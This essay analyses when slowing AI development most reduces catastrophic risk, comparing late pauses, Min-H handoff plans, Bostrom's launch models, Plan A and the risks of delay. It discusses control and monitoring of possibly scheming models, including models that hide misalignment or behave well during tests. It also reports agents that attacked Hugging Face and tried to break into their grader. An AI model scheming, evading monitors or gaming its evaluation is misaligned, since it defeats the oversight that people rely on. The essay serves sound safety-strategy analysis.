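Some people who want AI progress to slow down would save most of the delay for late in takeoff. They expect that researchers will by then be able to study models that closely resemble the dangerous ones, and that AI will do much of the research itself. If a company can delay for only a few months, they want it to do so when it can learn the most.

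### What changes near the end

Stein-Perlman gave an early version of this argument in *Slowing AI*, starting from what people would do with extra time. Besides technical safety research, governments need time to respond, and companies need time to understand the danger more accurately and act on it. A company may also need time to make its model safe. The extra money, time or lost performance this involves is called the "alignment tax". Researchers can invent safety methods years earlier, but a company can apply them only once it has the model.

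Other changes make a month more productive near the end. Stronger models help with technical research. Researchers know more about what the critical models will look like, so they waste less effort on designs nobody will use. The field is larger by then, and governments that once ignored the danger may be trying to address it.

Stein-Perlman also saw complications. More people will be competing for influence over AI, and the world may be changing much faster. Many of the advantages depend on people realising that critical models are near. A company that believes these models are still years away has no reason to act differently in the months before they arrive.

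Some kinds of early slowdown are compatible with saving time for later, because they leave a company's lead intact. Stein-Perlman thought that making compute more expensive would slow all companies about equally. Slowing the spread of ideas would mainly hold back the followers, giving the leaders more time to spend later. But a temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would mainly slow the leaders and let the others catch up.

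### Research at ten times the speed

If AI makes safety research ten times as fast, one month of it yields as much as ten ordinary months, provided that people can check the results. Gan's expression for the value of a month's delay, mA − w, gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose a company pauses in month 15 of takeoff, when AI is about halfway in capability between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. Suppose also that safety research runs at ten times its ordinary rate during the pause and Gan's other numbers stay the same. A one-month pause then lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 56 percent, whereas a one-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers it only to 72 percent. A three-month pause starting in month 15 lowers the risk to about 38 percent, slightly below the 40 percent that remains after a year's pause at the start.

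The late pause loses this advantage if the company or government can wait much longer. By month 15, about a quarter of the total hazard of takeoff has already passed, so a late pause cannot bring the overall risk below about 33 percent, however long it lasts. A pause of about fifteen months at the start of takeoff brings the risk below that figure, even with research at its ordinary speed. Faster research is therefore a much stronger reason to delay late when the delay will be short, as when a company uses up its own lead, than when governments can enforce a pause for years.

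The tenfold figure also has to apply to the whole research process, including the parts that people do. If AI does nine tenths of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, research becomes only about five times as fast. If people have to do half of the work to tell whether the results are right, research becomes 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI could at most double its speed. In Gan's model, a speed-up of 1.8 is not quite enough to make a month's delay in month 15 worth as much as one at the start. The case for late delay therefore depends heavily on how much of the work people can safely delegate to AI.

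### Pausing when AI could take over the work

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's alignment roadmap, a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), sets out when a company should pause. *AI 2040*, which they wrote with four others, is a scenario in which an international agreement delays superintelligence until 2040. The roadmap covers a harder situation, in which there is no such agreement and a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months. The company's leaders are willing to give up several months of progress for safety, but not to lose the race. Greenblatt and Larsen try to make the best use of that short delay. They call the roadmap a very rough draft, and they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice.

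They divide the company's path into four phases. The preparation phase has already begun and lasts until AI roughly triples the speed of AI research labour. During this phase, models are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research.

In the next phase, which Greenblatt and Larsen call mitigation and elicitation, models can help a great deal. They are also capable enough that scheming is a serious concern, since a model might pretend to share its developers' goals while working against them. The company keeps building stronger models while guarding against scheming and learning to get good safety research from the models it already has.

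The company then pauses, which means it stops increasing its models' general capability and spends most of its lead preparing for the handoff. At that point, people let AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, deal with outside threats and make strategic decisions. The company should save some of its lead for the final phase, after the handoff, when the AI systems will need time to proceed carefully. They will have to keep their successors trustworthy while either staying ahead of less careful competitors or finding a way to hold them back.

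By default, the pause starts at the lowest level of general capability that would allow a handoff if the AI were also trustworthy enough. Greenblatt and Larsen call this level Min-H, for "minimum handoff". An AI at this level can at least automate AI research and continuing technical safety work, perhaps after some narrow improvements to its skills, but it may still be badly misaligned. The company pauses to fix any misalignment and to make the AI better at safety work without making it more capable in general.

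How late in takeoff AI reaches Min-H depends on which skills it acquires last. A safe handoff might require conceptual research whose results are hard to check, and AI might be comparatively bad at such research. In that case, AI could already be speeding up the rest of AI research enormously by the time it reaches Min-H, so the company would be pausing when progress was extremely fast.

### Why neither sooner nor later

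The argument for pausing at Min-H rests on a comparison with pausing at a lower or higher level. At a lower level, AI gives researchers less help, and the models they can study are less like the ones they will have to trust. A company that paused there would use up months of its lead on slower research and have fewer months left once AI could speed the research up.

Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that smarter models would keep making safety research faster, which would be the reason to go beyond Min-H. They expect human understanding to become the bottleneck. A smarter AI might produce results more quickly, but the company would have to hold it back until people understood the results well enough to be sure they were correct. The AI would also be harder to control. Greenblatt thinks misalignment is much more dangerous in an AI far smarter than people, partly because people can no longer follow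 even roughly what it is doing.

By Gan's numbers, a pause can come too late. For a one-month pause in month 17 to reduce hazard as much as one in month 15 with research at ten times its ordinary speed, research would have to run at about 35 times its ordinary speed. If human understanding limits the speed-up to roughly ten, the later pause is much less useful.

The case for not stopping sooner also assumes that the danger before Min-H is fairly low compared with the danger after it, a premise Greenblatt and Larsen leave implicit. Otherwise, the company would take too much risk on the way. The premise is plausible if Min-H comes in the first two thirds of takeoff, since in Gan's model only about a tenth of the hazard has passed by month 12. By month 17, more than half of it has passed. If AI is slow to acquire the skills needed for a handoff, the premise could fail even if the rest of the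 argument is right.

Another reason Greenblatt and Larsen value late months is that AI could help lengthen the delay. A company could use its models to design better ways to verify an international agreement, or to demonstrate dangers so clearly that governments become more willing to slow down. One month of this work might add several months to the delay.

### Exceptions to the default

The company might have to consider stopping before Min-H if its control measures fail. Control means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned, for example by monitoring its actions and restricting its access to other systems. A natural place to stop would be the last model the company could reliably control. Greenblatt and Larsen nevertheless think that, with a lead of months, the company would probably reduce the overall risk by accepting some danger of losing control on the way to Min-H,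 which would give it more time to make the handoff safe. This judgement is much harder to defend if the company can get more time another way.

A company with an unusually large lead need not make that choice, because it could pause before Min-H and still have enough time for a second pause when it got there. An early slowdown could also use up little of the American companies' lead if their security is poor. If China's progress depends mostly on leaked American models and algorithms, slowing the American companies slows China too. They could then advance only as fast as China would without the leaks, and keep most of their lead for Min-H.

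In other circumstances, Greenblatt and Larsen would go further before stopping. One is when the company has control methods that work on smarter models and people can still keep up with the research. Another is when it has a very reliable way to prevent scheming up to some higher level of capability but hasn't finished preparing for the handoff. A third is when the company is so reckless that its safety team can't stop it and has to do what it can with stronger models.

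The company might also need stronger AI if it planned to avoid a handoff. One alternative is to emulate human brains on computers, so that people, or minds derived from them, could work at the speed of AI. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort using powerful AI. That is much faster than waiting about twenty years for children selected for intelligence to grow up, but a company with a lead of twelve months or less has almost no hope of finishing it.

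Greenblatt and Larsen do not expect companies to follow the plan. They think companies will scale past Min-H too quickly, then keep people formally in charge for so long that they can no longer keep up with what is happening. AI systems would then be managing their own development without anyone having decided they were ready. The threshold is also hard to recognise, so a company can miss it. It is therefore risky to advise companies to delay late if they are likely to use the advice only as a reason not to delay yet.

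### Bostrom's burst of safety progress

Bostrom also favours a pause near the end, but reaches that conclusion from a model of when to launch superintelligence. In his simpler models, safety work reduces the risk at a constant rate. His multiphase model lets the rate change and separates the time until AGI is technically ready (Phase 1) from a deliberate wait before full deployment (Phase 2).

| Stage | Length | Safety progress |
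|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years, depending on the scenario | Moderate |
| Phase 2a | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| Phase 2b | About a year | Fast |
| Phase 2c | Several years | Similar to Phase 1 |
| Phase 2d | Indefinite | Very slow |

During Phase 1, researchers can develop theories and study weaker models, but they do not know the exact algorithms that will produce AGI. Once they have the real system, they can run it in a confined setting, raise its capability slowly and see how it fails. The system may also help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress slows again as researchers solve the easier problems, and eventually only fundamental research remains.

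An example shows why such a burst favours late delay. Suppose the risk of launching AGI today would be 40 percent. Ordinary research lowers the risk by a tenth each year, and the first six months of work on the finished system halve whatever risk remains. If a company takes five years to build AGI and launches it at once, the risk is about 24 percent. If the company builds it in four and a half years and spends six months working on the finished system before launching on the same date, the risk is about 12 percent.

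Bostrom calculates the best pause in eight scenarios that differ in the time until AGI is available and the rate of safety progress. For a wide range of initial risks, the best course is a short pause once AGI is available. When there is a large initial burst of safety progress, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. After that, further waiting adds too little safety to justify its harms, which in the model are mainly the deaths that superintelligence could have prevented. In a variant where death rates become very low during the wait, the best pause is longer, but not dramatically, partly because most of the safety gains still come early and partly because the model gives less weight to benefits in the distant future.

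Bostrom then lets the decision-maker choose the length of Phase 1 as well. In many scenarios, it is best to launch earlier than would otherwise happen. In several others, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause, even though the launch comes no earlier. Safety progress is only moderate before AGI, so there is some benefit in reaching AGI sooner and spending the time saved with the finished system. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also thinks that the length of Phase 1 is harder to change than that of the pause, and that a small change to the pause probably matters more.

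The model assumes the burst, so its results do not show that one will happen. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect one, but researchers might also find that a more capable system is much harder to understand. The model also assumes that hurrying does no harm beyond leaving less time for safety research. If haste makes accidents more likely or pushes rivals to go faster, the benefit of saving delay is smaller.

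Hurrying also makes sense only if the pause happens. In the example above, a company that reached AGI two years early and then had to launch at once, perhaps because a rival was close behind, would face a risk of about 29 percent instead of 24 percent. A company that plans to hurry and then pause needs good reason to believe it will be able to.

### Learning whether a system is safe

A late pause may let people learn how safe a system is, as well as make it safer. Bostrom explores this in a version of the model where the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work then lowers the risk as before, and researchers run a new test each time it falls by a fifth of its previous value. A system whose current risk is 60 percent has a 60 percent chance of failing a test.

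The average risk starts at 50 percent, and safety work lowers it to 40 percent by the first test. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The decision-maker can then launch, or continue the safety work and wait for another result. The tests are good at identifying terrible systems, but they usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

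In most cases, the best policy leads to a short expected delay. The launch typically comes within a year or two unless the initial risk is high, in which case repeated failures lengthen the wait. Testing lets a company base the length of the pause on the results, but only if it has not already used up all the time it can spare.

In Bostrom's model, dangerous systems are always more likely than safe ones to fail a test. Real tests may lack this property, because a scheming AI might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A pass would then be much weaker evidence of safety. Bostrom also points out that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

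### The models available today

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier company Anthropic, applies similar reasoning to the present in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks the proposal to pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He likens studying such dangers in those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

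Current models, by contrast, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to advance alignment. He would also use the time for interpretability, more testing, and running AI development more reliably, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

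Two developments persuaded Amodei that companies should slow down now. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

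He proposes that independent evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies coordinate to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training and technical progress would continue, but more slowly.

Amodei also thinks time is worth more when there are better models to study, but he does not conclude that people should wait until AI can do the research. The Automated Coder has not yet arrived, so the year or two he wants would come largely before or early in takeoff. His argument depends on people studying the models, whereas Greenblatt and Larsen's depends mainly on the models doing the research. A company that accepted both arguments could slow down now and pause again at Min-H, if it had enough time for both.

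One difficulty with the comparison to bacteria is that people could repeat it at every stage. In two years, today's models may look just as primitive, and someone could say that slowing down in 2026 made little sense. Amodei's best answer is that current models already show some of the behaviour that researchers need to understand, such as attacking targets that nobody gave them. But he does not estimate how much a year of studying them would lower the risk, so his argument does not establish that the best time to slow down is now rather than somewhat later.

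In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, but wants to slow down for "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". One of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of the effect. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months, so a large part of the extra time would come after AI could do all the research. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day waiting period, which would delay the two milestones by about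 two and four weeks respectively if kept throughout takeoff. Starting a large training run six weeks late, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. All these estimates are highly uncertain.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks a year or two of extra time is far too little. He does not believe people are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. The group would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown of many years. Lifland also co-wrote *AI 2040*, so people who work closely together and expect AI to help with safety research can still disagree with the plan to keep going until it does.

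### Waiting beside a dangerous model

The main objection to late delay is that the company holds a dangerous model while it waits. By month 17 of Gan's scenario, safety research has to be 3.2 times as productive as usual just to make up for the danger of waiting. If it is ten times as productive, a one-month pause lowers the overall risk from 75 to about 68 percent.

Bostrom's model is a poor test of this objection because almost all the danger from AI in it comes at launch. Researchers in the model can study the finished system for a year with little risk that it escapes or sabotages their work. Bostrom does consider that systems close to AGI might make the outside world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons or raising the risk of a major war, and he treats this as a reason to keep the pause fairly short. Doubling the death rate during the pause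 changes its best length only modestly, but that result does not cover the case where the system itself is likely to cause a catastrophe.

Greenblatt and Larsen answer the objection by proposing control, which means closely watching a misaligned model and limiting what it can do, while still using it for research that people check. They distinguish Min-H from the highest capability at which control still works without too great a burden. If Min-H is the lower of the two, the company can pause there in reasonable safety. In Gan's terms, control lowers w. If research in month 17 were only as productive as usual, control would have to remove more than two thirds of the danger of waiting for a pause to do any good. If research were faster, a pause could help even if control removed much less of that danger.

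This is a good answer if control works on models that can automate AI research. Nobody can test that until such models exist, and MIRI's researchers doubt that developers could confirm it even then. The answer is weakest when Greenblatt and Larsen would continue to Min-H even though control might fail on the way. They accept that risk because they assume the company has only a few months to spend, and that spending them earlier would leave too little time to prepare for the handoff.

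A company that saves its lead may also lose it before using it. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it is racing to build the most capable AI it can control and intends to use its lead for alignment research once it gets there. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then. In the example with tenfold research in month 15, one month would still reduce the risk to about 56 percent, but a week would reduce it only to about 70 percent. A company whose lead is shrinking has to compare the month it could spend on safety now with the week it may have later, and the week is worth more only if research becomes several times as productive.

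## The case for a slow takeoff spread over years

A company that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead over competitors. Governments that slowed down together would have much more time and could lengthen the whole takeoff, as the AI Futures Project wants them to. Thomas Larsen, one of its researchers, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

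### From an agreement in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project calls its policy Plan A. In *AI 2040*, the scenario that illustrates it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. By the group's account, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if governments did not act, and the agreement delays it until 2040. The group recommends the plan but puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

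Under the agreement, companies publish their training methods and safety techniques, and train frontier models in data centres that both countries can inspect. Each country regulates its own companies. Semafor describes an initial pause in frontier development, lasting a couple of years, while the industry builds safeguards.

From the early 2030s, capabilities rise again under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at roughly the level of top human experts, and put huge numbers of AIs to work on alignment. If they become confident that AI is aligned, they allow superintelligence in 2040; otherwise the pause can continue indefinitely. The plan stretches takeoff over about five years, then pauses for about five more before superintelligence.

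Kokotajlo thinks top-expert-level AI is strong enough to double the economy every year but weak enough for people to control. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes its controls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The data centres have so little outside bandwidth that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor each model, and researchers deliberately build misaligned models to test whether they could escape. People first use the monitored AIs to develop more honest ones, which then do most of the alignment research. Ideally, that research leads to a new kind of AI that people can prove to be safe.

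Alexander also gives reasons not to go even more slowly. The agreement may collapse, or a secret project may catch up. Training also gets cheaper every year, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to build a dangerous AI. Meanwhile, the world still faces other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that aligned AI might reduce. The two countries therefore go as fast as they safely can.

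### Counting research instead of months

One of the plan's authors argues that the length of a slowdown is a poor guide to how much it lowers risk. Two other quantities matter more. Safety effort is the amount of relevant safety research that gets done, and the payable safety tax is how much efficiency developers can afford to give up for safety. (Stein-Perlman's "alignment tax" is the same idea.)

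The author thinks that solving alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. If governments freeze AI at a low level for ten years and people do all the research, they get ten years' worth. But if a five-year slowdown produces AI that makes safety research 50 times as fast by the end of the first year, the remaining four years yield 200 years' worth.

The advantage shrinks if people still have to do part of the work at their usual speed. If they do a tenth of it, the four years yield about 34 years' worth of work. If they do half, the four years yield only about eight, slightly less than the ten-year freeze.

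Kokotajlo doubts that people alone could solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that they could do it in a few years with a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people. He considers three months far too short, even with expert AI help, because developers may have to stop several times and redo training with a different design.

Safety research also has to be done on the right systems. A long slowdown before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have produced safety methods that researchers mostly had to throw away. Plan A therefore favors doing most of the research on models similar to the ones that will be dangerous, even though reaching such models sooner means taking some risks sooner.

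The usual example of a safety tax is keeping models' reasoning readable. Many current models reason in words, so people and other AIs can check for signs of bad intentions. Future models might reason more efficiently in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. A company in a race would find it hard to refuse the more efficient design, but under an agreement all companies can refuse it at once. Kokotajlo imagines a safe method that needs ten times as much compute. In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, so developers could make up the difference in under a year and a half.

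A five-year slowdown that does well on all these criteria might therefore reduce risk more than a ten-year slowdown at a low capability level. The same author warns that an early or badly run slowdown can be worse than none, since it may exhaust political support and give up a lead while chips accumulate. On balance, though, the author thinks even a crude slowdown is better than nothing.

The author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent with a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50 percent with a ten-year uniform slowdown, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are personal judgments, not results from a model. The scenarios also differ in more than the timing of delay, because the uniform slowdown imposes harsh limits on compute with no exceptions for safety research. Kokotajlo is less optimistic about Plan A and cites roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments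 adopt it. The 95 percent estimate also assumes that the plan goes well, but the group gives the agreement only about even odds of lasting ten years in good shape.

### Slowing compared with stopping

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, has tentatively argued that a slowdown is better than a pause if both cause the same total delay. In a slowdown, researchers can fix alignment problems as they arise. They also have more time to build AIs that are good at philosophy, which may help people decide what to do next.

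Suppose takeoff has six stages of three months each, and each stage brings a new problem that takes five months to fix. If a company pauses for a year at the start, researchers have plenty of time for the first problem but are two months short on each of the other five. If it spreads the year of delay evenly across the stages, each stage lasts five months and researchers can fix all six problems. A two-month pause in each stage would work equally well, so the benefit comes from having some delay left whenever a new problem appears.

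However, researchers can only fix the problems they notice, and a scheming model might hide its misalignment. Kokotajlo gives this as a core reason that alignment will take longer than a few months. In a slowdown that follows a fixed schedule, the company moves on to a stronger model whether or not researchers have found the hidden problem. A pause that lasts until they have good evidence of safety avoids this weakness if the evidence is reliable. Plan A includes such a pause at the top-expert level, where an undetected problem would matter most.

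Davidson has suggested that a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good once AI can help substantially with the problems people want to solve as it would before then, and that a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. If he is right, a slowdown should be gentle at first and much stricter later.

### Where to put twelve months

In Gan's scenario, the upper half of the capability range has three quarters of the hazard, so the scenario can show how a uniform slowdown differs from one concentrated in that half. The table applies Gan's formulas approximately to four ways of using twelve months. The column for basic assumptions uses Gan's constant safety yield. The last column assumes that extra months in the upper half produce five times as much safety knowledge, and that half of what researchers learn in earlier extra months no longer applies.

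| Use of the 12 months | Months in lower half | Months in upper half | Risk, basic assumptions | Risk, more productive late research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 15 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| Pause at the start | 27 | 3 | 40% | 53% |
| Uniform slowdown | 25 | 5 | 54% | 53% |
| Slowdown in the upper half only | 15 | 15 | 85% | 45% |

Under the basic assumptions, the concentrated slowdown is worse than no delay, because people spend an extra year with very dangerous models and learn no faster. If late research is five times as productive, the concentrated slowdown becomes the best of the four options. If it is three times as productive, the concentrated slowdown is only about as good as the uniform one, and a pause at the start is still better than either. Good control would help the concentrated slowdown most, since about three quarters of its hazard under the basic assumptions comes from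 models that already exist.

Plan A has many more than twelve months to use, so it can approach the top slowly and also stay near it for a long time. Suppose takeoff lasts five years and researchers learn at Gan's usual rate throughout. By the end, the danger of having a top-expert-dominating AI has fallen from 0.6 a month to about 0.016, and keeping AI at that level for five years carries about a 17 percent chance of catastrophe. If only half of the knowledge from the extra years still applies, the chance rises to about two thirds. These figures leave out control and faster research, and the plan needs at least one of the two to work if much of the early knowledge becomes obsolete.

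Early slowing might also make later slowing easier. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, says people should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later when it matters. If early slowing does help in this way, the assumption of a fixed twelve months makes it look less worthwhile than it is.

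### More chips or better algorithms

Governments that agree on the pace still have to decide how AI should improve. Plan A restrains new algorithms and lets compute grow, so that companies improve models mainly by making them bigger. Davidson's main criticism, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that the accumulated chips would make a race much faster if the agreement broke down. He would instead start by banning new chips and chip factories and allowing slow, controlled progress in software.

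This matters more if the risk without a plan is low. If a race today would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster race later can hardly be worse. But if the risk today is 10 percent because a compute shortage would prevent any sudden acceleration, the extra chips could create a danger that did not exist before.

Davidson accepts that scaling compute is probably the safer way to make AI more capable, since developers can use large models with readable reasoning instead of smaller ones that reason in neuralese. But he points out that people will eventually have to align neuralese models anyway, and that fairly capable, readable models could help them do it. He is unsure which approach is safer overall, but starting with software is easier to reverse. Governments can add chips later if software progress proves too dangerous, but if they start with chips, they would have to destroy valuable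 data centres to switch.

Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it. He still prefers Plan A because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that much of the misalignment risk comes from changes in how AI works, more than from running larger versions of the same design. And if compute stays fixed, a safety method that needs ten times as much compute slows progress tenfold, so developers have less room to use such methods.

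Others would rely even more heavily on the shortage of chips. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario estimated that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute might alone gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another participant responded to the plan by arguing that a much more efficient learning algorithm could make AI superhuman even on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict the publication of AI research too. Kokotajlo was open to this but worried that it would make the risks harder for the public to judge.

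### Relying on regulators

A slow takeoff requires people to decide repeatedly whether the next step is safe. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something very dangerous. The plan is meant to help them by making research public, so that outside scientists can examine it and rival companies have a reason to point out its dangers. This is better than a company judging its own work in secret, but it does not help much if nobody yet knows how to recognise a misaligned model.

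Kokotajlo accepts that someone who is very afraid of such mistakes should prefer to shut AI development down, an option the group calls Plan S. He thinks a shutdown would be harder to maintain than a slowdown, would give up much of what AI could do for people, and would leave the world exposed if a secret project kept going. He says he might support a shutdown instead if it proved more feasible and more stable.

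## The case that delay adds risk

The positions described so far all assume that delay lowers the risk of catastrophe at some stage, provided people use the time well. Critics argue that an extra month may achieve nothing or do harm. People stay exposed to existing dangers and wait longer for technology that could save their lives. A short pause could also turn into a ban that nobody manages to lift.

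### Exposure to existing dangers

Stopping technological progress is safe only if the world is already safe. Much earlier work on growth and catastrophe assumed the world was safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) because risky technology, such as nuclear weapons, already exists.

Their model starts with state risk, the equivalent of Gan's state hazard. Suppose a civilisation needs 100 years to get past a dangerous level of technology, with a hazard of 0.005 a year until then. The hazard adds up to 0.5, which gives a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. If progress is twice as fast, the chance falls to 22 percent. If progress stops halfway for good, the danger never ends, and catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

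Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less relative to staying alive. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, and faster growth brings the safer period forward.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add transition risk, the danger of the experiments that produce new technology, which is equivalent to Gan's step hazard. Going faster only brings the same danger forward if this risk rises in proportion to the pace of experimentation, but adds danger if it rises more than proportionally. They conclude, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, that the safest pace may then be limited but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

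For example, suppose that at today's pace the remaining state hazard adds up to 0.1 and the transition hazard to 0.4, and that halving the pace doubles the state hazard and halves the transition hazard. The risk is then 39 percent at today's pace, 33 percent at half the pace, 39 percent at a quarter, and 65 percent at a tenth.

This is a good argument against stopping technology forever, but a much weaker one against delaying AI by a year. A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* points out that stagnation might be safer if risk is low now but a very high peak lies ahead. At a hazard of 0.0001 a year, waiting 5,000 years would be as dangerous as going through a peak with a total hazard of 0.5. After a temporary wait, though, people still have to go through the peak, so waiting helps only if they use the time to make the peak less dangerous.

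The Kuznets curve also assumes that somebody can choose safety for the whole world. Carl Shulman objected to an earlier version of the model, in the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that countries may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which AI speeds up growth without reducing its own dangers, so faster growth raises the risk of extinction. If people are fairly averse to risk, even enormous growth justifies only a very small chance of extinction.

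For AI, the exposure argument depends on superintelligence removing other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligence as a single step that would either end in catastrophe or perhaps prevent all later catastrophes. Delay gives researchers more time to make that step safer, but other risks accumulate in the meantime. Those other risks are probably small over a few months. If they carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, a month's delay would increase hazard by less than 0.001. In Gan's scenario, a month's delay at the start of takeoff reduces hazard by 0.117.

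### When safety research achieves nothing

Gan applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's accounting to takeoff, where the growing danger comes from AI itself. Delay most clearly adds risk when safety research produces no useful knowledge, because slowing down then only adds state hazard. Gan proves (Proposition 7) that a constant limit on compute for capability research raises total hazard in this case, as long as some existing models are dangerous. The same is true if safety research is only very slightly productive.

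If a company is allowed to use only 7.7 percent of its compute for capability research instead of the usual 50 percent, its research is about 2.5 times slower at any given capability and total compute. Takeoff then lasts 30 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, from 75 to about 80 percent. The rise is fairly small because about 11 of the 12 extra months fall in the lower half of the capability range, where models are still relatively safe.

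Requiring companies to use older models for AI research does more harm. A 21-month lag also adds a year of delay, but most of the extra time comes late in takeoff. The probability of catastrophe rises by 16.8 percentage points, to about 92 percent.

Gan's formula gives an even larger contrast for a year's pause in which nobody learns anything and after which development continues as it would have done. The risk is about 76 percent if the pause comes at the start of takeoff and 97 percent if it comes in month 17. The exposure argument is therefore mainly an argument against late delay. It also doesn't rule out a permanent halt early in takeoff, because at the initial rate the state hazard would take about 49 years to add up to as much as a full-speed takeoff.

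These increases also depend on Gan's assumption that half of the hazard at full speed comes from existing models. If only a tenth came from them, the limit on research compute would raise the risk by about 1.2 points instead of 5.4.

Safety research can reverse the first result even if it is much less productive than in the basic scenario. The AI Futures Project would combine the limit on capability research with a 25 percent share of compute for safety. By Gan's formulas, this combination lowers risk if safety research is more than about 7 percent as productive as in the basic scenario. If safety research keeps its usual 5 percent share, the threshold is about 17 percent.

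Rules that delay development late in takeoff are less reliable. Gan compared the policies under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Reserving compute for customers and safety research lowered the probability of catastrophe in every version, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of using older models ranged from a 12-point increase to a 36-point reduction. Using older models worked best when safety research became more productive as models improved, or when danger continued after takeoff.

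### The cost to people alive now

Bostrom starts from the fact that people will die without superintelligence too. He asks what would be best for people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting standard. Suppose they have 40 years left to live on average, and superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Their life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever:

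(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Launching superintelligence is worth it for any risk below about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended their remaining lives from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

Launching now or never are not the only options, so Bostrom also models a launch that becomes safer the longer people wait. The risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at the current rate. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

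(current death rate − later death rate) ÷ (current death rate + rate of safety progress)

The death rates are 0.025 and about 0.0007 a year. The table uses Bostrom's formula to give the best delay in years.

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
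| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. Very slow progress means people die while waiting for little benefit, and very fast progress soon makes the launch safe enough. The longest waits are justified when the initial risk is high and progress is moderate, so that each year of research still helps noticeably.

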